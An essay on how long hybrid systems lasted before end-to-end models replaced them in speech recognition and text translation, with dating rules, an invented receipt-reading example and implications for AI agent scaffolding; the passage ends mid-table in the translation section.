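# How long hybrid systems lasted before end-to-end learning replaced them, and what that implies for agent scaffolding

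## Pipelines, hybrids and end-to-end systems, and how to date the change

An end-to-end system is a single trained model that turns a raw input, such as a sound recording, into the final output, such as a transcript. Few fields started with such a system. In speech recognition, translation, computer vision and board games, engineers first used neural networks as parts of systems they had designed stage by stage, and a single trained model took over the whole job later.

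The length of that middle period matters to people who build or forecast AI agents, because an agent is also a trained model inside an engineered structure. Its scaffold (or harness) is the code and prompts that control when a language model is called, what text it receives and which tools it can use. If such arrangements tend to last two years, a team should build as little scaffold as it can. If they tend to last fifteen, a good scaffold is worth a lot of work, and a forecaster who expects one model to take over its functions next year will be wrong for a long time. Watanabe, Hori and colleagues (2017) even used the same word in *Hybrid CTC/Attention Architecture for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, where they complained that speech recognisers relied on "the scaffolding of complicated legacy architectures".

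### One task, four designs

Suppose a phone app has to find the total on a photographed receipt.

A pipeline does this in separately built stages, each passing its output to the next. One program straightens the image, another cuts the print into single characters, and a third compares each character with stored templates. Hand-written rules then pick the total (the number to the right of "total", unless "sub" comes before that word), and a final check tests whether the items add up to it. If engineers replace only the template matcher with a neural network, the app becomes a hybrid system, in which a neural network does part of the work inside an engineered structure.

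A cascade is a chain of separately trained models joined by a readable intermediate result. One model turns the photograph into text, and a second model, trained only on text, finds the total in it. Speech translation is the standard example. *SpeechT* (2025) describes cascades in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a translation model translates it. Even a cascade with no hand-written rules differs from an end-to-end system, where one model learns from photographs paired with correct totals, and training on that single objective shapes every step in between. When dating the change, a cascade counts as a hybrid because an engineer chose where to split the task.

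Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, write out what the cut costs. Translated to the receipt, let x be the photograph, t a possible text and y a possible total. Probability theory gives

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(y | t, x) · p(t | x),

a sum over every text that the photograph might contain. A simple cascade uses p(y | t*) instead, where t* is the single most likely text. It commits to one reading, so a 3 misread as an 8 stays misread. The second model also has no access to the photograph, so bold print or position on the page cannot help it. Separate training adds a mismatch, because the second model learned from tidy text and now receives untidy text.

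An end-to-end model estimates p(y | x) directly and avoids these problems, but it needs photographs paired with totals, which may be scarce. The cascade can learn from any transcribed photograph and from any text with marked totals. Engineers can also tune each component of a cascade separately and, as *SpeechT* points out, substitute a specialised one for legal or medical text.

### Where the network sits in a hybrid

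A neural network can take any of four places inside a hybrid.

A neural network can supply features to an older classifier. The network turns each character image into a row of numbers, and a conventional statistical classifier uses them to identify the character. Speech researchers call this the tandem approach, and *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the ways deep learning entered the classical recogniser.

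A neural network can replace one component of a pipeline, as the neural character reader does in the receipt app. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Li, 2021) describes how a deep network replaced the older statistical model that scored sounds in speech recognition, while the language model and pronunciation lexicon remained.

The network can rescore, which means reordering the candidate outputs of an older system. For example, the old app might propose ten possible totals, which the network then ranks again. Rescoring is easy to add, but it can't help when the right total is missing from the list. Neural work on translation started largely this way. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes early attempts that reranked the output of a statistical system.

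The network can also do the main work, with engineered parts left around it. Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in pictures, long had this form. The network proposed boxes, usually several per object, and a hand-written rule called non-maximum suppression kept the highest-scoring box and deleted its neighbours. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes that rule as the detector's last manually designed component.

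A system can use neural networks in several places at once. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) describes a hybrid recogniser in which one network scored sounds and another rescored the results. A network that reorders ten candidates has taken over much less of the task than one that needs only a clean-up rule after it. The date of the first successful hybrid therefore means little without a note on where the network sat.

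### End-to-end is a matter of degree

Prabhavalkar and colleagues count eight things that speech researchers may have in mind when they call a system end-to-end:

- one joint model in place of separate components
- one search that weighs all the evidence before deciding
- joint training on a single objective
- a single kind of training data
- training from scratch, without help from earlier models
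- no outside knowledge sources, such as a pronunciation dictionary
- no vocabulary of word pieces from a separate procedure
- no task-specific structure built into the network

Few working systems pass all eight. Many end-to-end recognisers get their word pieces from a separate procedure, and the same survey notes that engineers usually add a separate language model to make use of text that has no matching audio.

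Sun and colleagues apply a narrower test to detectors, counting one as end-to-end only if it has no non-differentiable component. Training corrects a network by sending an error signal backwards through every step of the calculation, and a step that simply deletes boxes blocks that signal. But an engineered part need not block it. *Microphone Array Signal Processing and Deep Learning for Speech Enhancement* (2025) describes training in which the signal passes back through a beamformer, a formula that combines several microphones to favour one speaker, into the network that feeds it. The beamformer stays engineered while the training is end-to-end. One drawback is that a speech-cleaning stage tuned to one recogniser may work badly with another. In *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues (2020) turned a cascade into one jointly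 trained model that still produces an intermediate transcript. Sperber and Paulik therefore prefer to describe a space with many intermediate points.

So the label settles little, and each case needs a list of parts that records which ones learned from data and whether they learned together. For the receipt app it could look like this:

| Part | Pipeline | Hybrid | Cascade | End-to-end, one part left |
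|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the image | engineered | engineered | first model | joint model |
| Cut out characters | engineered | engineered | first model | joint model |
| Read characters | engineered | neural network | first model | joint model |
| Pick the total | engineered | engineered | second model | joint model |
| Check against the items | engineered | engineered | engineered | engineered |

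Most researchers would probably call the system in the right-hand column end-to-end, even though it keeps one rule. In doubtful cases, a useful test is whether the system still works without the leftover part. The joint model still returns one usable total without the sum check. A detector that depends on non-maximum suppression returns many duplicate boxes without it, so that detector is a hybrid.

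### Word error rate and BLEU

Dating a change of method takes scores, and two of them recur in the language fields.

Speech researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "the total is nine pounds" and the transcript reads "a total nine pounds fifty", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the error rate is three out of five, or 60 percent. Papers often quote relative changes, so a fall from 10 to 9 percent is reported as "10 percent relative". The measure is less informative at low error rates. For example, Lüscher and colleagues noticed that some of the errors left in their transcripts were spelling differences like "color" and "colour".

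A sentence has many acceptable translations, so the usual translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain the recipe. Count how many of the system's words also occur in a human reference translation, but credit each word no more often than a single reference contains it. (Otherwise "the the the the the" would score five out of five against a sentence with one "the".) Do the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The four resulting fractions, p₁ to p₄, go into

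BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. People usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU scores vary considerably with the settings used to compute them. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports that one English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with a single reference translation and 25.25 with two. Different ways of splitting and normalising the text shifted scores by up to 1.8 points. A one-point gap between BLEU scores from two papers may therefore come entirely from their settings.

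### Five dates and their rules

Five dates describe how a field moves from hybrids to end-to-end systems.

- The first hybrid win is the date when a hybrid first beats the best purely engineered or classical statistical system on a shared test.
- The first end-to-end system is the first that works on a realistic version of the task. It does not have to beat anything, but a toy version of the task does not qualify.
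- The benchmark crossover is the date when an end-to-end system first beats the best hybrid on a shared test. If a hybrid later retakes the lead, that reversal goes on record beside the first date.
- The deployment crossover is the date when large products switch from the hybrid to the end-to-end system. The evidence is usually a company's announcement, and the answer is often a span of years.
- The last-part removal is the date when the last engineered stage disappears from the leading systems. It depends entirely on the list of parts.

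Unless stated otherwise, the hybrid stage is the period from the first hybrid win to the benchmark crossover. We date each research result by when it became public.

The start and end of that stage are each marked by a claim that one kind of system beats another. To support such a claim, a comparison has to use the same test set and scoring for both systems, comparable training data, and the best system of each kind then known. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) found that nearly 40 percent of the papers it examined from 2019 and 2020 compared their systems with scores from other papers, often with no way of telling whether the scores were comparable. Test sets with the same name can also differ. Post found two versions of one popular English–German test from 2014 in circulation, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004.

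### An invented field

Here is a made-up history of receipt reading. A system's score is the percentage of receipts on which it gets the total wrong.

| Year | Event | Date under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A laboratory adds a neural character reader to its own pipeline and cuts errors from 40 to 20; another group's classical system already scores 15 | None: weak baseline |
| 2002 | In a public contest with one training set for everybody, a hybrid scores 12 and the best classical system 14 | First hybrid win |
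| 2005 | One network reads totals from clean scans of a single shop's receipts | None: toy version |
| 2008 | Most large expense apps now run hybrids | None of the five |
| 2009 | One network reads totals from ordinary photographs and scores 18; the best hybrid scores 9 | First end-to-end system |
| 2010 | A company's end-to-end model scores 7 against the best hybrid's 8, after training on a hundred times as many receipts | None: unequal data |
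| 2012 | With the same training set, an end-to-end model scores 6 and the best hybrid 7 | Benchmark crossover |
| 2013 | A new hybrid scores 5 and leads for a year | Reversal, on record |
| 2018 | The largest expense apps switch to end-to-end models | Deployment crossover |
| 2020 | The leading systems drop the hand-written sum check | Last-part removal |

The 2010 result does not date the change, but it is worth noting because it suggests that a shortage of data was limiting the end-to-end method. The crossover stays at 2012 despite the 2013 reversal, which indicates that the actual changeover took about two years.

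How long the hybrid stage lasted depends on how you date it. Some people would date its start to the first neural component, in 1990, and others to the year when hybrids had become normal in products. The end date is just as debatable.

| Start | To benchmark crossover (2012) | To deployment crossover (2018) | To last-part removal (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neural part in any pipeline (1990) | 22 years | 28 years | 30 years |
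| First hybrid win (2002) | 10 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| Hybrids normal in products (2008) | 4 years | 10 years | 12 years |

The same history yields anything from 4 to 30 years, a factor of more than seven, and no single figure in the table is wrong. Much of the spread comes from mixing research dates with product dates. Products trail research by six years at both ends of this story, so a research-to-research count and a product-to-product count both give 10. Start with a research result and end with a product, and the lag inflates the figure to 16; do it the other way round and the figure shrinks to 4. (Real lags need not match so neatly.)

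Products do trail research. Li wrote in 2021 that end-to-end models led most speech benchmarks, while a large share of commercial recognisers still used hybrids. Accuracy was only one consideration for a product, along with short delays, output while the user is still talking, and easy adaptation.

An observer in 2011 would also have known only the minimum length of the hybrid stage, which had lasted nine years and had not ended. Such cases are called censored, and leaving them out of an average biases it downwards, because the stages that are still running tend to be the long ones.

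### Weak baselines, unequal data and misleading names

A laboratory that has just built a new kind of system has more reason to tune it than to tune the old one it is meant to beat, which is the problem with the 1990 entry in the invented history. Lüscher and colleagues put real effort into both kinds of speech recogniser and also compared their scores with the best from other groups. Their results show how much tuning matters. On the easier of their two test sets, with the full training data, a plain hybrid had a word error rate of 4.4 percent and a plain end-to-end model had 4.8 percent, a relative gap of about 8 percent. The best versions had 2.3 and 2.8 percent, a relative gap of about 18 percent. The hybrid won both times, but if the two systems had been closer, the choice of version could have decided the winner.

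Unequal training data distorts comparisons more, and equalizing the data does not fully solve the problem. When Lüscher and colleagues trained the two plain systems on 100 hours of speech, the hybrid's error rate was 5.8 percent and the end-to-end model's was 14.7 percent. With 960 hours, the gap nearly closed. In speech translation, the amount of data can even change which design wins. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) reports a direct model that beat a matching cascade when both had the full training data and lost when both had only part of it. Earlier studies had disagreed about which design was better. A crossover date should therefore be reported with the amount of training data. Sperber and Paulik ask for comparisons under at least two data conditions, which most papers do not provide.

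People can reasonably disagree about what "comparable" should mean when the two designs learn from different kinds of data. A speech-translation cascade can use transcribed speech and translated text from unrelated sources. A pure direct model can use neither and needs speech paired with translations. Restricting both to the paired data removes the cascade's main advantage, while letting each use whatever it can leaves the direct model with less data. In most cases, it is fairer to give both systems access to the same pool and accept that one may be unable to use part of it. Contests with a fixed list of permitted data come close to this. They also label exceptions. *ELITR Non-Native Speech Translation at IWSLT 2020* (2020), for example, marks several of its recognisers as "unconstrained" because their training data went beyond what the task allowed.

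The last kind of error comes from names. In speech recognition, "hybrid" by itself normally means a neural network combined with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model of how sounds follow one another. But the "hybrid CTC/attention" recogniser of Watanabe and colleagues combines two end-to-end methods, so it is an end-to-end model, with no hidden Markov model and no pronunciation dictionary. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) is a training method that keeps letters in the same order as the sounds, and attention lets a network weigh different parts of the recording for each letter. Anyone who dated the hybrid stage by searching titles for "hybrid" would wrongly count this model as part of that stage.

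The meaning of "cascade" shifts in the same way. *Have best of both worlds* (Ye, Mazalov and colleagues, 2021) ran a hybrid recogniser and then an end-to-end recogniser on the same speech, and called this "cascading". The combination made 8 to 10 percent fewer errors than either recogniser alone. Judged by its components, it is a hybrid, because it still includes an engineered recogniser. An end-to-end system that claims the benchmark crossover has to beat combinations like this too.

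## How long hybrids lasted in speech recognition

Speech recognisers were pipelines long before they used neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) still described the classical design as the one most systems used.

- The recogniser cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and a hand-designed formula turns each slice into a row of numbers.
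- A hidden Markov model represents each speech sound as a chain of states, usually three. It can stay in one state for several slices, so a drawn-out "two" passes through the same states as a quick one.
- A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, gives the probability of a slice's numbers for each state.
- A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each word.
- A language model gives the probability of a word sequence, usually from counts of short sequences in a large body of text. It prefers "call two people" to "call too people", which sounds identical.
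- A search looks for the word sequence W that best explains the recording X, meaning the one that maximises p(X | W) · P(W).

The Markov model, the mixtures and the dictionary together supply p(X | W), and the language model supplies P(W). There are too many word sequences to score them all, so the search drops unpromising ones early.

Lüscher and colleagues built a recogniser of this kind from scratch for their 2019 comparison and published the error rate at each stage. They used LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, and the figures below are for the easier test set.

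| State of the recogniser | Word error rate, % |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, each sound modelled alone | 24.1 |
| Each sound modelled together with its neighbours | 12.9 |
| Adjustments for the individual speaker | 8.4 |
| Neural network in place of the mixtures | 4.4 |
| Further training on whole utterances | 3.8 |
| Neural language model in the search | 2.6 |
| Second neural language model rescoring the results | 2.3 |

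The network in the fourth row depended on the rows above it because it learned from the Gaussian system's labels, which gave the state each slice belonged to. The hybrid therefore still needed the mixtures for training, even though the finished system didn't use them.

### Neural networks before 2009

Around 1990, Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and other researchers put a neural network where the Gaussian mixtures had been. The swap takes one line of algebra. A network that looks at a slice x estimates P(s | x), the probability of each state s, while the Markov model needs p(x | s). Bayes' rule gives

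p(x | s) = P(s | x) · p(x) / P(s).

The factor p(x) is the same for every state, so it can't affect which state scores highest. Engineers therefore divide the network's output for each state by how common that state is and leave the rest of the recogniser unchanged.

Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012) report in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that most early hybrids handled small vocabularies and ignored the effect of neighbouring sounds. By their account, later hybrids modelled context, and some beat Gaussian systems, but only on some tasks and by small margins. Hinton and colleagues attribute these limited gains to the hardware and training methods of the time, which couldn't handle many-layered networks and large amounts of data. Gaussian systems were also easier to train on many computers at once and to adapt to a new speaker.

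By about 1999 many researchers had changed approach. The classical recogniser was improving steadily, and they wanted to use it directly instead of inventing a neural equivalent for each improvement. In *Tandem connectionist feature extraction for conventional HMM systems*, Ellis, Hermansky and Sharma (2000) fed a network's outputs to a conventional recogniser as its input features. In a talk that May, Ellis (2000) reported average word error rates of 13.7 percent for the Gaussian-mixture system, 9.3 percent with a network in place of the mixtures, and 7.4 percent for the tandem arrangement. He attributed the improvement to the two kinds of model extracting different information from the same training data.

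The advantage did not carry over to a harder task. *Tandem investigations* (Ellis, 2001) tested tandem features on noisy, spontaneous speech with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. The features helped a lot when the recogniser modelled each sound alone. Once it modelled sounds in context and adapted to the conditions, the difference disappeared, though Ellis considered the comparison "not quite fair". Early hybrid wins therefore deserve some suspicion, because a network can greatly improve a simple recogniser without improving a complete one.

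### Deep networks replace the mixtures

Deep networks, which have many layers, first did well in 2009 on TIMIT, a small test in which systems identify individual sounds. Results on full vocabularies soon followed. Dahl and colleagues trained a hybrid on 24 hours of spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search and raised the share of queries transcribed entirely correctly from 63.8 to 69.6 percent. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, dates the discovery to 2010 and calls it arguably the field's largest gain from a single technology. By 2012, Hinton and colleagues had reported improvements on five tasks.

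| Task | Hours of training speech for the hybrid | Gaussian system, % errors | Deep hybrid, % errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0, with more data | 12.3 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |

On Switchboard, a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours of speech and using several extra processing passes had a word error rate of 18.6 percent. The hybrid matched it with less than a sixth of the data, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the hybrid's advantage.

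This worked in 2010 and not in 1990 partly because the networks were deeper. On the same Switchboard test, a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4 percent, worse than the Gaussian system's 27.4. Adding neighbouring slices to its input lowered the rate to 25.7, and a seven-layer network reached 19.6. Faster computing also helped. Dahl and colleagues needed about four days to train their best system with a graphics processor and estimated three months without one.

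The winning hybrid's largest single gain came from using more of the Gaussian system's structure than earlier hybrids had. A one-layer network that predicted plain sounds got 59.3 percent of development queries right. A network of the same size that predicted the Gaussian system's context-dependent states got 68.1 percent, better than the Gaussian system's own 65.5. Four more layers added only about two points.

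The design then spread quickly and kept improving. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014) describes deep networks as a central component of nearly all leading recognisers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, a 2016 paper from Microsoft, reports a word error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard conversations, against 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. Microsoft's system combined several acoustic networks with several separate neural language models.

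### What the end-to-end designs removed

Three designs competed to replace the hybrid, and each removed different parts of it. Li sets out how they work.

CTC, published in 2006, removed the need for slice-by-slice labels from an older system. The network outputs one symbol per slice, either a letter or a blank, and a fixed rule merges repeats and deletes blanks. The sequence "blank, blank, t, blank, e, a, m, m" becomes "team", and so do many others. Training raises the total probability of all the sequences q that collapse to the correct text y:

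P(y | x) = Σ_q ∏ₜ P(qₜ | x).

Because the model can output letters, it doesn't need a pronunciation dictionary either. But it predicts each symbol from the recording without taking the other symbols into account, so it captures little about which letters or words usually follow one another. A separate language model still had to supply much of that information.

Attention models, which researchers applied to speech in 2014 and 2015, brought that job inside the network:

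P(y | x) = ∏ᵤ P(yᵤ | x, y₁, …, yᵤ₋₁).

Each new piece of text now depends on the whole recording and on all the text produced so far. In Listen, Attend and Spell, the "listener" corresponds roughly to the old acoustic model, the "attender" to the alignment of sounds with text, and the "speller" to the language model, and all three are trained together. The drawback is that the model normally has to process the entire utterance before it produces any text.

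The recurrent neural network transducer, which Alex Graves proposed in 2012, avoids that delay. It also uses the text written so far, but only the part of the recording that has already arrived:

P(yᵤ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yᵤ₋₁).

At each step, a transducer outputs either a piece of text or a blank that moves it to the next slice of audio. This suits live captions and phone assistants, and by 2021 the transducer had become the most popular end-to-end design in industry.

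The first end-to-end recognisers that Li cites date from 2014, among them a CTC system by Graves and Navdeep Jaitly and Deep Speech, from the Chinese company Baidu. A working alternative therefore existed only about four years after the deep hybrid's breakthrough, but end-to-end systems took longer to replace hybrids.

### The contests, from 12,500 hours to 960

Google published the first convincing win for end-to-end models in December 2017. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained an attention model on 12,500 hours of voice-search recordings and compared it with the company's production hybrid. The end-to-end model had a word error rate of 5.6 percent on voice search, against 6.7 percent for the hybrid, and 4.1 percent on dictation, against 5.0 percent for the hybrid.

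The model's basic version had an error rate of 9.2 percent, compared with 6.7 for the hybrid. Using word pieces instead of letters and a richer form of attention reduced the model's rate to 8.0, and three changes to the training procedure then brought it level with the hybrid. Training directly on the expected number of word errors put the model ahead, at 5.8. Rescoring the candidates with a separate language model, built from word counts, lowered the rate by another 0.2 points. The model would therefore have beaten the hybrid without that engineered part, which took up 80 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 for the network itself.

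Google's production system was a strong baseline, and both recognisers were tested on the same recordings. But those recordings were private, so no other laboratory could test a better hybrid on them. The result also came from more transcribed speech than most groups had.

On public data, hybrids stayed ahead for a while. *Attention-based sequence-to-sequence model for speech recognition* (2018) claimed a record word error rate of 3.43 percent on the easier LibriSpeech test set. But the published results that Lüscher and colleagues collected the following year include 3.2 percent for a combination of eight hybrids. On the harder test set, their own hybrid had an error rate of 5.0 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for their own attention model. Both had 960 hours of transcribed speech and extra text for their language models. With 100 hours of speech and simpler versions of both systems,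 the error rates on the harder set were 18.6 percent for the hybrid and 40.8 percent for the attention model.

Neither system in that comparison used data augmentation, which enlarges a training set by adding altered copies of the recordings. SpecAugment, a 2019 method from Google, blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency, so the network learns to recognize speech from incomplete input. An attention model trained this way reached error rates of 2.5 percent on the easier set and 5.8 percent on the harder one. The hybrid was still better, at 2.3 and 5.0 percent, but most of the gap on the harder set had closed without any more recorded speech.

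The end-to-end systems in Li's survey show how quickly the rest went.

| System | Year | Easier set, % | Harder set, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hybrid of Lüscher and colleagues, no augmentation | 2019 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Attention model with SpecAugment | 2019 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Attention model with "semantic mask" training | 2019 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Conformer transducer with SpecAugment | 2020 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
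| w2v-BERT, also trained on untranscribed speech | 2021 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The 2019 lead on the harder set is a tenth of a point, and augmentation might well have helped the hybrid too. In 2020 the Conformer, which combines attention with filters for local sound patterns, made about a fifth fewer errors than the hybrid on that set, so 2020 is the safer date for the crossover on 960 hours. However, Ye and colleagues found in 2021 that running a hybrid and an end-to-end recogniser together worked better than either alone.

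### Why products kept the hybrid

Li, who works at Microsoft, wrote in 2021 that only a few years earlier, few people had expected end-to-end models to replace hybrids. The hybrids that companies still ran had features the new models lacked.

Streaming was the most visible of these. The best LibriSpeech scores came from models that processed the whole utterance before transcribing it. In 2020, one transducer design had a word error rate of 2.0 percent on the easier test set with the full audio available, and 2.7 percent when it had to transcribe as the speaker talked. On the harder set, the rates were 4.6 and 6.6 percent. An end-to-end model that beat the best hybrid when both had the full audio could therefore fall behind that hybrid's full-audio score when streaming. Transducers also tended to delay their output until they had processed more audio, and researchers had to change the training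 to discourage this.

Adapting end-to-end models to a new field was harder still. A hybrid's language model learns from text alone, so a company that wants to transcribe medical dictation can train it on medical documents. An end-to-end model needs speech paired with transcripts, which are scarce in a new field. Researchers got around this by adding an external language model, generating artificial speech from the new text, or splicing together recorded words from old training data to form new sentences.

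Contact lists were a related problem, because an English recogniser will usually miss a Chinese name unless it is given that name from the user's phone. Hybrids could raise the probability of a few relevant phrases during recognition. Li describes end-to-end models that took such phrases as an extra input but struggled once the list grew beyond about a thousand. Adding a completely new word was easy in a hybrid but largely unsolved in an end-to-end model.

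Smaller size gave end-to-end models one product advantage from the start. For the first pass, Google's 2017 hybrid needed 7.2 gigabytes and the end-to-end model needed 0.4, a difference that matters on a phone. Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that a streaming end-to-end model running on a device had surpassed the company's conventional server model in both quality and speed. Li and colleagues at Microsoft claimed a similar improvement over a strong hybrid that year, including in customisation. These papers show that the main product obstacles were falling by 2020, but not when most products switched.

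The separate language model outlasted the rest of the hybrid, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues still described it as a usual addition in 2023. A recogniser like Google's still counts as end-to-end by the leftover-part test, because it works nearly as well without the separate language model. Most systems in 2021 also kept the hand-designed formula that turns sound into numbers, though wav2vec 2.0 (2020) learned directly from the sound wave. This evidence doesn't show whether some products still use hybrids in 2026, and the deployment date below is only a lower limit.

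### Five dates and three possible clocks

| Event | Date in speech recognition | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First hybrid win | 2010 | 2009 on single sounds; small wins on some tasks in the 1990s |
| First end-to-end system | 2014 | The CTC method itself dates from 2006 |
| Benchmark crossover | 2017 with 12,500 hours; 2020 with 960 hours | The 2017 test was private |
| Deployment crossover | After 2021 | No upper limit |
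| Last-part removal | Not by 2023 in typical systems | Separate language models were optional |

The argument for counting from 1990 is that the essential design already existed. Bourlard and Morgan's network had the same role in the recognizer as the deep networks of 2010, and some hybrids of the 1990s beat Gaussian systems. That makes 1990 the right starting point for measuring how long a field can take to get from its first neural component to a single trained model.

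The dating rule also requires a win over the best classical system, and the early evidence for that is poor. The margins were small, and Gaussian systems remained dominant for two decades. However, Dahl and colleagues describe neural (tandem) features as important to many leading recognisers by the time the deep hybrids arrived, so a tandem system may have achieved the first hybrid win in the 2000s. The results from 2000 and 2001 are too mixed to establish the year.

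| Clock starts | To 2017 crossover | To 2020 crossover | To deployment crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First networks in the recogniser (1990) | 27 years | 30 years | more than 31 years |
| Tandem features (2000) | 17 years | 20 years | more than 21 years |
| Deep networks replace the mixtures (2010) | 7 years | 10 years | more than 11 years |

For comparison with other fields, the best start date is 2010, when hybrid systems first showed a large gain over well-tuned classical systems. The gain soon held up on several tasks in several laboratories. Counting from 2010, the hybrid stage in speech recognition lasted seven to ten years, with the shorter figure for a company that had Google's data. The twenty years before 2010 were the time neural networks took to become good enough to be worth building a recogniser around.

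## How long hybrids lasted in text translation

The classical design for text translation was the phrase-based system, and neural networks were easier to add to it than to a speech recogniser. Engineers build a phrase-based system from millions of translated sentence pairs. A program matches the words in each pair, then records in a phrase table which short word sequences translate each other and how often each match occurs. To translate a new sentence, the system splits it into phrases found in the table and tries their translations in different orders. It builds many partial translations from left to right and drops the weak ones as it goes.

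A weighted sum decides which candidate wins. For a source sentence f and a candidate translation e,

score(e) = Σⱼ λⱼ · hⱼ(f, e),

where each hⱼ is a feature, meaning one way of scoring the candidate, and λⱼ is its weight. The phrase-based system that Schwenk, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2006), in *Continuous Space Language Models for the IWSLT 2006 Task*, describe had eight features:

- the phrase table's probability in each direction (two features)
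- a word-by-word dictionary's probability in each direction (two features)
- a language model
- a bonus for each word
- a bonus for each phrase
- a penalty for moving phrases around

Engineers then tune the weights to get the highest BLEU score on a set of practice sentences.

A neural network's score can be added to this sum as a ninth feature. The score doesn't have to be a probability consistent with the others, and if it doesn't help, tuning can give it a weight near zero. An invented example uses the French sentence "Il est fort en maths". The scores below are logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

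| Feature | Weight | "He is strong in maths" | "He is good at maths" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Language model | 0.5 | −8.0 | −7.0 |
| Total without the network | | −6.0 | −6.5 |
| Neural score | 0.5 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Total with the network | | −9.0 | −8.5 |

The phrase table prefers the literal translation, because "fort" usually means "strong", and the language model's objection is too weak to overrule it. The neural score tips the balance. (In practice engineers would tune all three weights again after adding it.)

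Koehn (2017), in the draft textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation*, points out that each weight in the sum is fixed, so the system can't learn, for instance, to give the language model less influence in short sentences. However complex a neural feature is internally, it still adds only one number to the sum, multiplied by one weight.

### From rescoring words to rescoring sentences

The first neural feature was a better language model. When a word sequence was missing from the training text, a standard language model estimated its probability from shorter sequences. The neural model represented each word as a list of numbers, so what it learned about one word carried over to similar words. It could therefore give sensible probabilities to sequences that were missing from the training text.

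*Continuous Space Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk, Déchelotte and Gauvain, July 2006) used a neural language model to rescore an older word-by-word system's English translations of Spanish parliamentary speeches. Four months later, Schwenk, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa tried the method on a phrase-based system. For each sentence in a collection of tourist phrases in Mandarin, Japanese, Arabic and Italian, they took the 1,000 best candidate translations and replaced the old language model's scores with neural ones. BLEU scores rose for all four languages. Some of the gain was in fluency, as when "we arrive time is two thirty" became "we arrive at two thirty".

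These early gains have two weaknesses as evidence. The tourist task provided at most about 326,000 words of English for training, which suits a method that generalises well from little text. The neural model also slightly lowered the Arabic test score when used with a second type of statistical system, which treated translation as a sequence of bilingual word groups. Still, *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) reported gains of more than 2 BLEU points over a strong baseline for French and Arabic, so the benefit was not confined to small tasks.

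Neural language models scored the English output without using the source sentence. *Smooth Bilingual N-gram Translation* (Schwenk, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2007) went further by using a neural network to estimate translation probabilities. Other groups were slow to follow. Koehn attributes this to the amount of computation required, and adds that many groups lacked graphics processors or the experience to use them.

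The hybrid that persuaded many people came in 2014. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, gave the language model a view of the source. Their network predicts each target word tᵢ from the target words before it and from a window of source words around position aᵢ, the source word that lines up with it:

P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₙ, …, tᵢ₋₁, s₍ₐᵢ₋ₘ₎, …, s₍ₐᵢ₊ₘ₎).

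Devlin and colleagues added a joint model to a system that already had many features and gained 3.0 BLEU points on an Arabic–English test from a 2012 evaluation. Two years later, Ding, Duh and colleagues (2016) added joint models for six translation directions in *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2016*, which changed scores by between −0.1 and +0.6 points.

Two other papers from 2014 used the same phrase-based baseline and the same English–French test, so their gains are easy to compare. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) trained two networks on the phrase table. The first compresses a source phrase into a list of numbers, and the second uses that list to estimate the probability of a given target phrase. This probability gives each phrase pair in the table one extra score.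 *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) scored whole sentences in a similar way, using five large networks to rescore the baseline's 1,000 best candidates.

| Date | What the neural network scored | Translation task | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
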